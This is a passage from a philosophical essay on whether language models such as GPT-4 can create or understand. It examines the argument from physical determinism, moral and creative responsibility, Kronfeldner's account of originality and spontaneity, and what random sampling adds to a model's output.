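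| Explaining one's choices | Can its maker say how and why it wrote the lines? | Unconfirmed, because GPT-4 got its own rhyme scheme wrong |
| Curiosity | Did a wish to find something out lie behind it? | Not creative, as far as anyone can tell |
| Social vision | Can people properly take it as a vision of how the world should be? | Not creative in this high sense, but few human couplets would be |
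| Living body | Did a living, perceiving creature see something in a new way? | Not creative |
| Tuning | Did it come from a structure that makes such work likely? | Slightly creative |
| Ability | Could its maker do this again, and not by chance? | Slightly creative, going by GPT-4's other poems, since one couplet can't settle it |

Some of these verdicts depend on how GPT-4 worked in 2023. A system that drafted ten couplets, discarded nine and rewrote the remaining one to give "unites" its missing object would remove the doubt about evaluation. If it also described the changes accurately, that would be evidence that it could explain its choices. The verdicts that depend on consciousness, curiosity or a living body would not change, however good the final couplet was.

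## The argument from physical determinism and what follows from it

Some people would reach a verdict on GPT-4's couplet without any of these accounts. GPT-4 is a machine, they say, and physical causes fixed every word it wrote, so it can't have created or understood anything. The common reply is that a brain is a machine too. In steps, the reply goes like this:

1. Physical causes fix everything a person thinks.
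2. People nevertheless create things with understanding.
3. So physical causes can fix everything a system does without preventing it from creating with understanding.

If this is right, nobody can show that a language model lacks understanding or creativity just by pointing out that physical causes determine its output.

### From clockwork to neural networks

The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie made a famous early case for the reply in *Man a Machine*. Elie Luzac published the book anonymously in Leiden in late 1747, with 1748 as its date, according to the notes to *Machine Man*, a modern translation. In it, La Mettrie wrote that a machine can feel, think and tell good from bad without contradiction. He considered thought a property of organised matter, much as electricity is.

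His evidence came from medicine and daily life. Opium puts the will to sleep, and coffee rouses the imagination. He tells of a Swiss bailiff who was a fair and even lenient judge when he fasted but could have an innocent man hanged after a large dinner. Such cases show that thought depends on the body, but not that it is only a bodily process. A believer in an immaterial soul can say that the soul needs the body as a pianist needs a piano, and plays badly on a damaged one. Anyone who holds that view will reject step 1.

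The inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had built a mechanical duck and a mechanical flute player, and La Mettrie thought a mechanical man that talked would take still more skill but was "no longer to be regarded as impossible". He thought such a machine would need the right organisation. To ask whether matter can think, he wrote, is like asking whether matter can tell the time. A watch can, unlike a lump of brass, because of how its parts are organised.

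In Langland-Hassan's version of the argument, a critic may say that a neural network's input and weights entirely determine its output, so the network can't have the spontaneity that creativity needs. Langland-Hassan accepts that the output is determined but replies that, on most scientific accounts of the mind, the brain's neural activity is just as subject to deterministic laws, and that this doesn't undermine human creativity.

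List (2025) applies the same reasoning to free will in *Can AI systems have free will?* He quotes Dennett's remark that people consist of about a hundred trillion cells, each a "mindless mechanism". If people have free will anyway, List says, an AI system's mechanical make-up doesn't by itself rule out free will. He then gives three separate conditions that the system would have to meet.

### The valid conclusion and the invalid one

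Let $F(x)$ mean that physical causes fix everything $x$ does, and $U(x)$ mean that $x$ creates with understanding. The critic's objection depends on a general principle:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(F(x)\rightarrow \neg U(x)\bigr)$$

The principle is that nothing creates with understanding if physical causes fix its behaviour. A single exception refutes a principle of this form, and according to steps 1 and 2, people are exceptions. The argument is therefore valid, and a critic who wants to keep the principle has to deny step 1 or step 2.

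People often draw the stronger conclusion that language models understand what they write. To infer this from the fact that physical causes fix their output, one would need a different principle, $\forall x\,(F(x)\rightarrow U(x))$, which says that anything whose output is fixed by physical causes understands what it produces. That principle is plainly false. Physical causes fix every digit on a pocket calculator's display, but the calculator doesn't understand arithmetic. They also fix the path of an avalanche, which isn't an artist even if it leaves a beautiful new pattern on a mountainside.

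"A language model could understand" is harder to assess, because "could" is ambiguous. The claim follows if "could" means only that this objection doesn't rule understanding out, but in that sense an avalanche could understand too. It doesn't follow if "could" means that a network of this kind is capable of understanding, since something else about the network might prevent it.

The same point can be put in terms of evidence. Learning $F$ about a system should change the odds that it understands according to this formula:

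$$\frac{P(U\mid F)}{P(\neg U\mid F)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(\neg U)}\times\frac{P(F\mid U)}{P(F\mid \neg U)}$$

If physical causes fix everything in the world, then $F$ is certain whether or not the system understands, so the last fraction is 1. The fact that a model is a physical system is then no evidence for either side, and someone who thought a model had a one in ten chance of understanding its poem should still think so.

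The argument works for any definition of "understanding", as long as the definition stays the same throughout. Whether the word means an ability to see what depends on what or something a person has to feel, people have it and physical causes don't exclude it. But someone switches definitions if they use the second, more demanding sense in step 2 and then credit a model with understanding because it passes a test of ability.

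### Determined, physical or computational

People who say that a brain is "just a machine" may mean that laws and earlier events determine every thought, that thought is a physical process, or that thought is information processing. These claims are independent. A soul that obeyed strict psychological laws would have thoughts that were determined but not physical. On many interpretations of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a radioactive atom will decay, though the decay is physical. Digestion is also physical, but few people would call it information processing.

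Despite its name, the argument requires only that thought is physical. Step 1 can be the claim that physical processes, with or without some chance, produce all human thought. Step 3 is then the claim that an entirely physical system can still create with understanding. This version would not have to change if quantum events turned out to make brains slightly unpredictable.

Developers can easily give a model the element of chance that a critic might say separates people from models. The program can pick each token using random numbers from a device that measures quantum noise instead of from an ordinary generator. The couplets would look no different, and it is hard to believe that the device would make the model understand them. If undetermined events matter in people, it must be because of how the rest of the brain uses them, which the critic would have to explain.

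The argument would have a much stronger conclusion if it claimed that thought is information processing. If people understand by processing information, then being an information processor doesn't exclude understanding, and Searle is wrong. The claim that people are physical machines doesn't refute Searle, because he has always agreed with it. Defenders of language models sometimes argue for the physical claim and then assume the computational one, but whether brains compute is a separate dispute.

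In *We Aren't Just Computers*, Aaron Hertzmann accepts that physical laws govern everything but rejects the inference that, because people are just computers, computers could be artists. He says people also resemble steam engines, because they burn fuel and have measured it in units of heat since the 19th century, but that this doesn't make them just engines. He considers computation a very useful model of the brain, but not a description of what a person is. His position is consistent, so someone can accept the argument from physical determinism without conceding anything about computers as artists.

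### Which objections it answers

The argument best answers the objection "It's just mathematics." In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner compare this objection to saying that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings. The same objection would apply to the brain, whose activity is only a collection of neurons firing. They add that such an objection would be sound if it came with evidence that a system of hammers, neurons or matrix multiplications can't do the thing in question.

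The word "just" in "it just predicts the next word" is also hard to use consistently. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that a strict critic shouldn't even grant that a model predicts words, because at the lowest level it only does arithmetic. Anyone who prefers to say that it predicts the next word has already moved to a higher level of description because it captures something the arithmetic leaves out, so they need a reason not to go higher still.

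The complaint that a language model "only follows its program" can mean two things. It can mean that fixed laws govern the model's every step. The argument from physical determinism answers this, because fixed laws may govern every step in a brain too. The complaint can also mean that a programmer did all the interesting work beforehand. The argument doesn't address this second meaning, which is about where the ideas came from. The usual reply is that nobody wrote the rules a trained network follows.

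| Objection | What the argument does to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "It only follows its program" | Defeats it, if the complaint is about fixed laws | Physical laws govern brains too, and people create |
| "It is just mathematics" | Defeats it | "Just neurons firing" would equally rule out human thought |
| "Physical causes fixed its output" | Defeats it | They fixed the poet's lines as well, or left them partly to chance, which a model can also have |
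| "It only predicts the next word" | Weakens it | The description doesn't exclude understanding, but researchers still have to find out what the network learned |
| "Its words have no link to things" | Leaves it standing | A person has such links, whatever causes the person's thoughts |
| "It has no body" | Leaves it standing | Step 2 is about people, who have bodies |
| "It feels nothing" | Leaves it standing | People feel things, and feeling may be what understanding requires |
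| "It has no purposes of its own" | Leaves it standing | A physical system may or may not have purposes |
| "A program lacks the brain's causal powers" | Leaves it standing | Searle already accepts that brains are physical machines |

The objections in the lower half of the table all concern something that people have and models may lack. Some of these objections may be wrong, but pointing out that brains are physical can't refute them.

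### What the sceptic has to do next

The argument does put pressure on sceptics to say how models differ from people. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that anyone who thinks a model can't have beliefs because "it's just doing matrix multiplication" must either accept that neurons rule out beliefs in people or explain why the reasoning applies only to the model.

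They give two conditions that a debunking explanation of this kind must meet. It has to compete with the explanation in terms of beliefs or understanding, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it has to be the better of the two. An account of someone's neurons doesn't normally compete with an account of what that person wanted. Similarly, an explanation in terms of matrix multiplication may not compete with one in terms of understanding. It is also a poor explanation in one respect, because it fits whatever the model writes, so it doesn't help predict what the model will get right.

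Grzankowski and colleagues allow that some debunking explanations succeed. The descriptions of feelings in a model's training text are enough to explain why the model produces similar descriptions, and this explanation does compete with the claim that the model is reporting its experience. It relies on a specific fact about the model's training, and it wouldn't apply in the same way to a creature that had never come across anyone else's descriptions.

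If people have a feature that language models lack, the feature must also matter for understanding to count against the models. One way to check is to look for people who lack it. Someone who is completely paralysed can still follow an argument, so the ability to move can't be necessary for understanding one. The check works less well for feeling, because nobody can identify a person who clearly has no feelings at all and test how much that person understands.

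Hertzmann says there is an important difference between people and computers but that no one knows what it is. That position is reasonable in principle, since goldsmiths used tests to tell gold from brass long before anyone had a theory of atoms. A sceptic without a theory of the difference likewise needs some task or observation on which people and models reliably differ for reasons connected with understanding.

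This pressure on sceptics doesn't create a presumption that models understand. People can deny that an avalanche understands without first saying how it differs from a person. For a language model, any presumption has to come from what the model does. Grzankowski and colleagues base theirs on behaviour, and cite Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal whose letters would convince anyone that they came from a mind. Harnad says it would be arbitrary to deny the pen-pal a mind just because it turned out to be a machine. The argument from physical determinism answers one objection to inferring a mind from the letters, but all the evidence for that mind comes from the letters themselves.

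List limits such inferences by crediting a system with choice only if explaining it as an agent is clearly better than the alternatives. We can describe a chess computer as an agent that wants to win, but describing it as a device that maps each position to a move seems to explain its play equally well. List therefore wouldn't credit it with free will, and he says the same of a thermostat. This standard separates people from calculators, which the argument from physical determinism can't do.

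### The reading on which nobody creates

The argument can also run backwards. Consider three claims:

- Physical causes fix everything people think.
- People create with understanding.
- Nothing creates with understanding if physical causes fix everything it does.

The three claims can't all be true. Those who accept the argument from physical determinism reject the third, and those who believe in immaterial souls can reject the first. Others reject the second and conclude that people don't create either.

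Mark Twain presented a version of this view in his dialogue *What Is Man?* (1906), in which an Old Man tells a Young Man that a human being is merely a machine. Asked for his reasons, the Old Man begins with what a steam engine is made of. He then argues that people's thoughts come from outside influences and don't originate with them, and the two men discuss what this means for personal merit.

We can't choose between these responses by logic alone, but we have a good reason to keep the second claim. Teachers can tell a pupil who understands a proof from one who has memorised it. The pupil who understands it can repair a missing step and see which assumptions the proof needs, while the other gets lost if the letters change. Discovering that physical causes fixed both pupils' thoughts wouldn't remove that difference, or the difference between writing *Macbeth* and copying it out.

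The Old Man's view doesn't support ranking human poems above a model's, because it lowers both equally. A critic who says GPT-4 can't create because it is a machine, but who also thinks people are physical systems, is closer to the Old Man's view than they may realise.

*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) describes a related mistake, the tendency to think that people must think like language models because language models can speak like people. Capraro calls this a bias, since similar output doesn't show that similar processes produced it. He offers its social effects as hypotheses. One is that people will replace questions about someone's reasons and commitments with talk of inputs and outputs. He thinks mechanistic explanations of behaviour are compatible with responsibility, but objects to treating them as a substitute for reasons. The argument from physical determinism doesn't support this bias,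 because a brain and a language model can both be physical without working in the same way.

### Whether anyone deserves credit

Determinism may seem a greater threat to credit than to creativity. If physical causes fixed a poet's every word, it is fair to ask what she deserves praise for. The philosopher Galen Strawson thinks that, in one sense, nobody deserves praise or blame for anything. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, sets out what he calls the Basic Argument. In outline:

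1. When people act for a reason, they do what they do because of the way they are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what they do, they must be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be responsible for that, they must have chosen to be that way, in the light of values and preferences they already had.
4. They must then have chosen those earlier values too, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
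5. Nobody can complete such a series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

Strawson uses "ultimate responsibility" to mean the kind that would make it at least intelligible that someone could justly go to heaven or hell for what they had done. He argues that his conclusion holds whether or not determinism is true. The philosopher Robert Kane holds that people shape their own characters through difficult choices whose outcomes are partly undetermined. Strawson replies that if an undetermined effort happens to turn out well, the person is merely lucky.

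Strawson is writing about moral responsibility, but the same reasoning applies to poems. Suppose a poet ends a line with "sill" because she has a good ear. If she spent years training it, she did so because she already cared about verse and had the patience to practise, and any choice to develop those traits would have depended on traits she already had. If credit for a poem requires ultimate responsibility, neither she nor a language model deserves credit.

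This is a problem for Paul and Stokes, who hold that to call something creative is to praise someone who is responsible for it. If they meant ultimate responsibility, Strawson's argument would imply that *Guernica* isn't creative. So they need a weaker kind of responsibility, and they can't use determinism to deny it to models while granting it to Picasso.

Strawson reports that his argument convinced almost all the students he discussed it with, and that only two rejected it in fifteen years. Yet in the interview *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, he says he can't really accept the conclusion himself. His difficulty reflects human psychology rather than a flaw in the argument. Hartman objects more directly in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, arguing that some parts of common sense support the demand for self-creation and others contradict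 it, which weakens Strawson's case for step 2. For creative work, common sense seems mostly to contradict the demand, since people readily praise natural gifts.

Even a complete sceptic about responsibility can still give some kinds of praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* explains that such sceptics reject the idea that people deserve praise or blame simply for what they have done. Admiring a poem doesn't require believing that idea. La Mettrie thought that someone who regarded people as machines would pity the wicked without hating them and would still admire beauties and virtues, including natural gifts. A reader could admire a model's couplet in this way as easily as a poet's.

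### Credit for responding to reasons

Most philosophers think that determinism leaves room for more than admiration. List cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, meaning that they think free will is compatible with determinism. On this view, a thief acting on a post-hypnotic command isn't responsible, but one who simply wanted the money is, even though causes determined both thefts. Strawson objects that this isn't the ultimate responsibility people care about. Many compatibilists accept that it isn't ultimate responsibility, which they think is impossible.

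Some people hold that the poet deserves credit only if the poet could have written something else. List thinks this is possible even in a deterministic world, because what can happen depends on the level of description. Suppose two slightly different brain states both count as "looking for a rhyme for 'still'", and physical laws lead from one to "sill" and from the other to "hill". Each exact state has only one outcome, but someone described only as looking for a rhyme could go either way. An opponent will say that the poet was in one exact state, from which only "sill" was possible. List answers that choices belong to the level at which people explain what agents do, so determinism at the lower level is irrelevant. If so, the same holds for a model whose behaviour is best explained as choosing.

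John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed an influential compatibilist standard that avoids this dispute. It requires that the process behind an action respond to reasons. As *Against Coercion* (2026) explains, a system meets the weak version if, in at least one alternative situation with a sufficient reason to act differently, the system would recognise that reason and act on it.

GPT-4's couplet shows how this could apply to creative work. Its second line ends with "unites", and an editor might point out that the line leaves out what creativity unites. A poet who responds to reasons would revise the line after that complaint, but not if the editor complained only that the word had six letters. Imagine two language models, one that rewrites the line after any complaint and one that rewrites it only after the complaint about what is missing. Physical causes fix what both models do, but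 only the second responds to the reason. Models can therefore differ from people, and from each other, on this standard even if determinism is true of all of them.

*Against Coercion* holds that current language models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. This is a modest claim, because the weak standard requires a system to respond to a good reason in only one alternative situation. A system that would fix a bad line once in a thousand tries could meet that standard, but few people would give it much credit for its poetry. Credit for creative work seems to depend on how many kinds of good reasons a system responds to and how reliably it ignores bad ones.

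*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that sceptics about moral agency in AI also require it to act for reasons, not merely in accordance with them. A calculator that shows 12 for 7 + 5 acts in accordance with arithmetic, but the rules of arithmetic aren't its reason for showing 12. List's account of control suggests a way to tell the difference. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the action wouldn't have happened without it but would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. If a model changes "unites" because some internal state registers the missing object, then removing that state should leave the word unchanged, and if the word still changes, something else was responsible.

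The standard also raises the question of understanding again, because it requires a system to recognise a reason. A system that recognises that "unites" needs an object understands something about the line. So compatibilists can show that determinism doesn't rule out credit, but they have to find out what a model understands before they can give it any.

Moral responsibility may require much more than creative credit does. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) concludes that people shouldn't regard language models as bearers of moral judgment or responsibility. Even if that is true, a model could still deserve some credit for a poem. List similarly separates free will from moral responsibility, which he says also requires a capacity for moral thought. At five, Mozart had the sense of which notes worked that he needed to compose, but no court would have held him to a contract.

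Some creative work may not even need responsiveness to reasons. Langland-Hassan cites the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, who argues that creative achievements can deserve praise even if they are effortless, outside the artist's rational control and independent of the artist's values. An example would be a melody that comes to a songwriter in the shower. A defender of the compatibilist standard can answer that the songwriter still decides whether the melody is worth keeping, and would drop it if they noticed it was someone else's. But if Kauppinen is right about the melody itself, a model could deserve the same sort of praise for a line it never assessed.

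## Whether creativity requires freedom from prior causes

Some philosophers hold that nothing can create if earlier events determine what it does. Since they also think people create, they conclude that earlier events don't determine everything people think. On this view, the argument from physical determinism fails at its first step, and a language model that runs fixed arithmetic on fixed weights can't create anything.

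### Genuine novelty and Mozart's symphony

Carl Hausman defended such a view in *A Discourse on Novelty and Creation* (Hausman, 1975). In a later edition, which the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner quotes in *Explaining creativity* (2017), he describes genuine novelty as "unaccounted for by antecedents and available knowledge". Hausman argues that if causes fully explain a work, it was already implicit in what came before and so is not new. In that case, an imagined demon who knew all the facts and laws could have known the work in advance.

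But a work can follow from earlier facts and still be unknown until someone produces it. Every theorem in Euclid follows from his axioms, yet somebody still had to find the proofs. If nothing that follows from what came before could be new, no proof would ever have been creative. Hausman could answer that mathematicians discover rather than create, but he would then have to deny that even an ingenious proof is creative.

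The philosopher of science Karl Popper used Mozart as an example in *The Open Universe* (1982). According to Székely's *Indeterminizmus, kvantummechanika és akaratszabadság Karl Popper „nyitott világegyetem”-ében* (2016), Popper thought it absurd that a physicist or physiologist could predict every detail of Mozart's G minor symphony by studying Mozart's body, especially his brain, and his surroundings. In Scientific American's *The Paradox of Karl Popper*, he says determinism means that someone who knew enough chemistry and physics could "predict what Mozart will write tomorrow", which he calls "a ridiculous hypothesis".

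Popper also had general arguments against such predictions. The London Review of Books' review of *The Open Universe* mentions his points that a tiny error about the present can grow into an enormous one about the future, and that no calculator can predict its own future. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could forecast the symphony, but they don't show that it was undetermined, because determinism doesn't imply predictability. Popper himself distinguished "scientific" determinism, which he defined by exact prediction, from the "metaphysical" claim that the future is as unalterable as the past, which he considered untestable.

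It is not clear that Mozart would be any less creative if a physicist could predict his score. To get the score right, the physicist would have to work out which phrases Mozart would try and which he would reject, so the calculation would have to follow his composing in detail.

Popper argued that denying determinism wasn't enough to explain human creativity, because mere indeterminism makes it "a matter of sheer chance" (quoted in Frederick 2010, *Popper and Free Will*). His solution relied on World 3, his name for the realm of abstract human products such as theories, arguments and pieces of music. Existing music and its internal laws guide a composer without determining the result, and Popper called this loose guidance "plastic control".

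Frederick objects that the guidance comes from World 3 and the composer's freedom is whatever the guidance leaves open, so freedom is still the chance element. Székely makes a similar objection about the symphony itself, arguing that the parts that belong to Mozart are the ones his personality and abilities determined, and that any parts nothing determined, not even Mozart, are not his. I think this is the decisive difficulty for Popper's example, because the symphony would owe less to Mozart the freer it was from causes.

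### Kronfeldner's dilemma

Kronfeldner calls the kind of freedom that Hausman requires metaphysical freedom, meaning a freedom that exists only if determinism is false. She argues that anyone who equates creativity with it faces a dilemma:

- Suppose that people are wholly part of nature, so that their actions can in principle be explained. Then nobody has metaphysical freedom and nobody is creative, although nearly everyone agrees that some people are.
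- Suppose instead that people are not wholly part of nature and do have metaphysical freedom. Philosophers usually think that either all human beings have it or none do. Then everybody is creative, and equally so, although some people are plainly more creative than others.

She adds that a free act needn't be creative. Someone may vote for a party with complete metaphysical freedom, but it would be a stretch to call the vote creative.

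The dilemma works against the claim that creativity and metaphysical freedom are the same thing. Hausman could retreat to the claim that creativity requires metaphysical freedom along with other things, such as talent. He could then answer the second half of the dilemma by saying that everyone is free but only some people are talented. But the first half would still apply, because he would have to accept that a discovery in physics could show that Mozart never created anything, even if it changed nothing we know about how Mozart worked.

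To show that creativity doesn't require metaphysical freedom, Kronfeldner has to explain what kind of freedom it does involve. She had already answered in *Creativity Naturalized* (Kronfeldner, 2009) that creativity is opposed to certain causes, not to causation as such. She names two conditions, both of which come in degrees.

Originality means being partly independent of an earlier work's causal influence, whether that influence comes through direct copying or through another person. This explains why a creative idea needn't be new in all of history. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newton's invention of calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first, because Newton didn't get it from Leibniz.

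Spontaneity is partial independence from the causal influence of what a person already knows. It rules out following a routine, even one's own. A potter who invents a technique and reuses it for another pot isn't copying anybody, but making that second pot isn't creative. A spontaneous act can still have a goal. People can search hard for a solution, but they can't produce an insight on command the way they can raise an arm.

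### Kekulé's snake

Kronfeldner's main example is August Kekulé's idea that the benzene molecule is a ring. Kekulé reported that he dozed off by the fire and saw rows of atoms twisting like snakes, until one snake seized its own tail. Historians have collected evidence that the report is inaccurate, so Kronfeldner uses the dream only as an illustration.

If Kekulé's dream of a snake happened as he said, many causes could have produced it. He had studied architecture before chemistry and was skilled at picturing shapes, and he might have seen snakes at a zoo. These influences don't make him less creative, because they had nothing to do with benzene. His knowledge of chemistry and his wish to solve the problem made success more likely but weren't sufficient. He also needed something from outside the problem, and Kronfeldner calls its arrival a coincidence. Coincidences are surprising and practically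 unpredictable, but they can happen even if everything has a cause. Her account of creativity relies on them instead of metaphysical freedom.

One difficulty is deciding which prior knowledge a spontaneous idea must be independent of. Kekulé already knew about snakes, so spontaneity can only require independence from what he knew about molecules, or about solving problems of this kind. If he had regularly used animal shapes to work out the structure of molecules, the same dream would have been close to routine. The condition therefore depends on a judgement about the usual approach to a problem, which experts in the field can often make.

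### Copying and routine in a language model

Physical causes produce a language model's output whether it is reciting *Macbeth* or writing a line nobody has written before. Researchers can use Kronfeldner's conditions to tell these cases apart by examining whether the model copied an original and whether it followed a routine, rather than whether its output had causes. They can investigate both questions without settling whether determinism is true.

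In principle, developers could test originality simply by training a second model on the same text, minus the suspected source and everything that quotes or paraphrases it. If a model trained without any trace of *Macbeth* still compared sleep to someone mending a sleeve, it would be in the same position as Boden's twelve-year-old girl. But training a large model twice is expensive, and removing every borrowing from Shakespeare may be impossible. Searching the training text for matching phrases is much cheaper, though it can miss a borrowed idea in new words.

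It is easier to show that an idea wasn't copied if nobody had it before. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. The model can't have copied the disproof, since nobody had found one, though it may have borrowed some of the steps.

Novelty of this kind doesn't guarantee spontaneity. When a model multiplies two six-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, it may produce a new answer by a familiar method. Much of a model's verse may be like this. GPT-4's couplet about a spark igniting "in silicon and code" probably appears nowhere in its training text, but that text contains many thousands of examples of the procedure it follows, which is to rhyme on a set subject with a stock image.

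Spontaneity is a harder condition for a model to meet than originality, although originality can be harder to check. For a well-documented field, the training text contains textbooks, worked examples, criticism and advice to beginners as well as finished works. The more of a field's methods a model has learned, the more of what it does in that field counts as applying a known method. This is also true of a well-read human expert, but few experts have read as much of their field.

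The breadth of the training text also helps the model. Kekulé needed the image of a snake as well as his knowledge of chemistry, and a language model has learned about snakes, architecture, dance and almost everything else people write about. It therefore knows a great deal that the usual approach to any given problem doesn't use. A model that solved a geometry problem with a tool from a distant field would show some spontaneity, even if the tool was standard in that field.

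The algorithm that a model's network carries out is arithmetic, not a plan for writing. It therefore doesn't show that the model can never be spontaneous, as a critic may claim it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gaut thinks that following an algorithm excludes creativity because an exact plan tells the maker in advance what the outcome will be and how to reach it. Reading instructions to multiply some numbers and add others doesn't teach anyone how to write a couplet or reveal what the couplet will be. The arithmetic runs the network, much as the rules by which neurons fire run a brain. Whether the model is also following a routine for writing verse is a separate question.

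### Speech that circumstances do not compel

An older tradition asks for a different kind of independence. René Descartes wrote in 1637 that someone could build a machine that spoke, even in response to what was done to its body. But he thought it could never arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever was said to it, as even the dullest people can. His follower Géraud de Cordemoy added in 1668 that people show they have minds when their words have no fixed connection with their own state or surroundings but still give the listener relevant new ideas.

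The linguist Noam Chomsky revived this idea as the creative aspect of language use. He says that people are "incited and inclined" to speak in certain ways, but not compelled. On his account, ordinary speech has no upper limit on what can be said and isn't tied to identifiable stimuli, but is still appropriate to the situation. Vincent Carchidi applies the idea to language models in *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* (2026). He accepts that models are highly productive, meaning they can form endless new structures, but says that both critics and admirers mistake this productivity for creativity.

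Much of the case comes from Chomsky's 1959 criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain speech as responses to stimuli. Chomsky objected that we can't identify the stimulus until we hear the response. Someone looking at a frosted window may say that the frost has killed the tomatoes, that the heating is broken, or that their grandmother hated January. After each remark, we can find something about the window to call the stimulus, but we couldn't have used it to predict the remark.

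Carchidi argues that there is no such difficulty with a language model. It produces an output whenever it receives an input, and apparently only then. He holds that this would be true even if the model understood the disproof it had written, so in his view understanding wouldn't make the model creative.

His argument shows that we can predict from a prompt when a model will respond, but not that we can predict what it will write. Someone who knows only that a user asked for a poem about frost can't predict the couplet, just as someone who knows only the question can't predict a person's answer. Chomsky's objection to Skinner concerned the content of speech, and people and models are much more alike in that respect than in when they speak, since people also start conversations.

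Carchidi notes that Chomsky uses "stimulus-free" as a synonym for "uncaused", but these are different properties. A woman alone in a bare room may say, "I should have rung my brother." Nothing in the room prompted the remark, yet her memory and the state of her brain may have caused it. Conversely, a Geiger counter clicks in response to a stimulus, the radiation that reaches it, even if nothing determines when an atom will decay.

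Carchidi considers the suggestion that complicated inner states cause human speech. He replies that this doesn't explain how people choose, from endless possible sentences, the few that suit the occasion. He is right that nobody has explained this yet, but an unexplained ability can still have causes, and he allows that scientists may one day find an explanation. The creative aspect of language use is therefore good evidence against Skinner's theory but very little evidence against determinism.

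### Agents that run for days

An agent can work for days on a single request. Every call to the model still has an input, so the network never becomes free of stimuli in Carchidi's sense. That reasoning doesn't extend to the whole system, because by the thousandth step most of the input may be notes the system wrote and the results of actions it chose, and nothing a person typed will explain why it opened one file rather than another.

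Carchidi thinks this only puts more time between the human request and the action. He considers Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Agents wrote more than 120,000 posts within days, and some discussed unions or a new religion called Crustafarianism. But people had to register the agents and direct them to post on particular subjects, and a "heartbeat" function periodically prompted them to take part. He concludes that their behaviour remained bound to identifiable inputs.

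He is right about Moltbook if people supplied the subjects. The heartbeat alone would be weaker evidence, since alarm clocks and calendars also prompt people without determining what they do at work. An initial request can't by itself compel everything that follows. An architect may spend a year on a building because a client sent her a letter, but nobody would say the letter compelled her to put the staircase where she did.

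Still, the architect could have turned the commission down, and she wanted things before the letter arrived. An agent typically has no project until somebody gives it one. So long-running agents can meet the condition for individual steps but mostly fail it for the purposes behind those steps. A system with a lasting memory and no assigned task would be a better candidate if it raised its own subjects at suitable moments.

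Carchidi would also require that other people judge the behaviour appropriate, and that they do so without treating the machine as an extension of themselves. The second requirement concerns the judges as much as the machine, and he doesn't describe an observation that would show when it had been met. Without one, it is hard to see how any artificial system could pass.

### What randomness adds

If the trouble with a model is that its input fixes its output, adding chance might seem to help. For a single token, the process has the form

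$$y=f(w,x,r)$$

where $w$ is the network's weights, $x$ the text so far, $r$ a random number between 0 and 1, and $y$ the token that the software prints. Take the line "And frost lay white along the", with the probabilities from the earlier example at temperature 1: 0.67 for "sill", 0.24 for "hill" and 0.09 for "road". The software prints "sill" if $r$ is below 0.67, "hill" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "road" if it is higher.

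Ordinary software gets $r$ from a program that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers. If a certain seed gives 0.70, the model will end the line on "hill" every time it runs with that seed, provided the arithmetic runs identically (in practice, supposedly identical settings can still give different texts). A second run repeats the line because it has the same causes as the first. The model isn't copying the earlier line, since nothing from the first run reaches the second.

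With a new seed for each run, the last word varies. Of a thousand runs, about 670 will end in "sill", 240 in "hill" and 90 in "road". The expected numbers are the same if $r$ comes from a quantum device. Yet if a work can be creative only when nothing beforehand fixed it, only the model with the device could be creative. That is implausible, since both models would have the same network, the same knowledge of rhyme and the same range of couplets they might write.

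Popper had made much the same point about people. In a passage that the website Information Philosopher reproduces, he discusses a model of human decisions in which an amplifier turns a single quantum jump into a large effect. He says that tossing a penny would do just as well as the amplifier, and that neither resembles a rational decision.

The random number doesn't depend on the meaning of "frost" or the sound of "still". Everything that makes "hill" a tolerable ending comes from the probabilities, which depend on what the network learned. If the software ignored the network and drew all fifteen words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of this couplet would be about one in $10^{70}$.

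For the same reason, chance can't supply understanding. A pupil who answers a multiple-choice question by tossing a coin doesn't understand the subject, even when the answer is right. Understanding why "road" is a bad ending means seeing that the rhyme depends on the vowel and the final consonant. A random choice can't reflect that understanding, because it doesn't depend on anything in the poem.

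Chance can still be useful to something that recognises a good result. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that real gains in knowledge must come from exploring "blind", because anyone who could foresee the result would already know it. Kronfeldner replies that if "blind" means only that people make mistakes, his account describes creativity without explaining how good ideas arise. People also don't generate ideas the way mutations arise, since what they know affects which ideas they try. A model's sampling is guided too, because its training makes some words far more likely than others.

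A random draw is a coincidence in Kronfeldner's sense, as unrelated to the poem as a visit to the zoo is to benzene. But the zoo gave Kekulé an image with a useful shape, whereas the number 0.70 contains no idea that a model could use. A closer parallel would be giving a random dictionary word to a model stuck on the structure of a molecule. "Snake" might help if the model could work out that a snake can bite its own tail and that a chain of carbon atoms might close in the same way. An ordinary random-number program could pick that word just as well as a quantum device could.

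## Whether a brain and a language model are relevantly the same kind of machine

Sceptics can accept the argument from physical determinism and still hold that brains understand and language models don't, if they can name a difference that bears on understanding. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several, but a difference that is decisive on one theory of understanding may be irrelevant on another.

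### Causal powers and the simulated storm

Searle agrees that people are machines, but he thinks understanding depends on the chemistry of the brain. He argues that a program that simulates understanding therefore doesn't understand, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet and simulating lactation doesn't produce milk.

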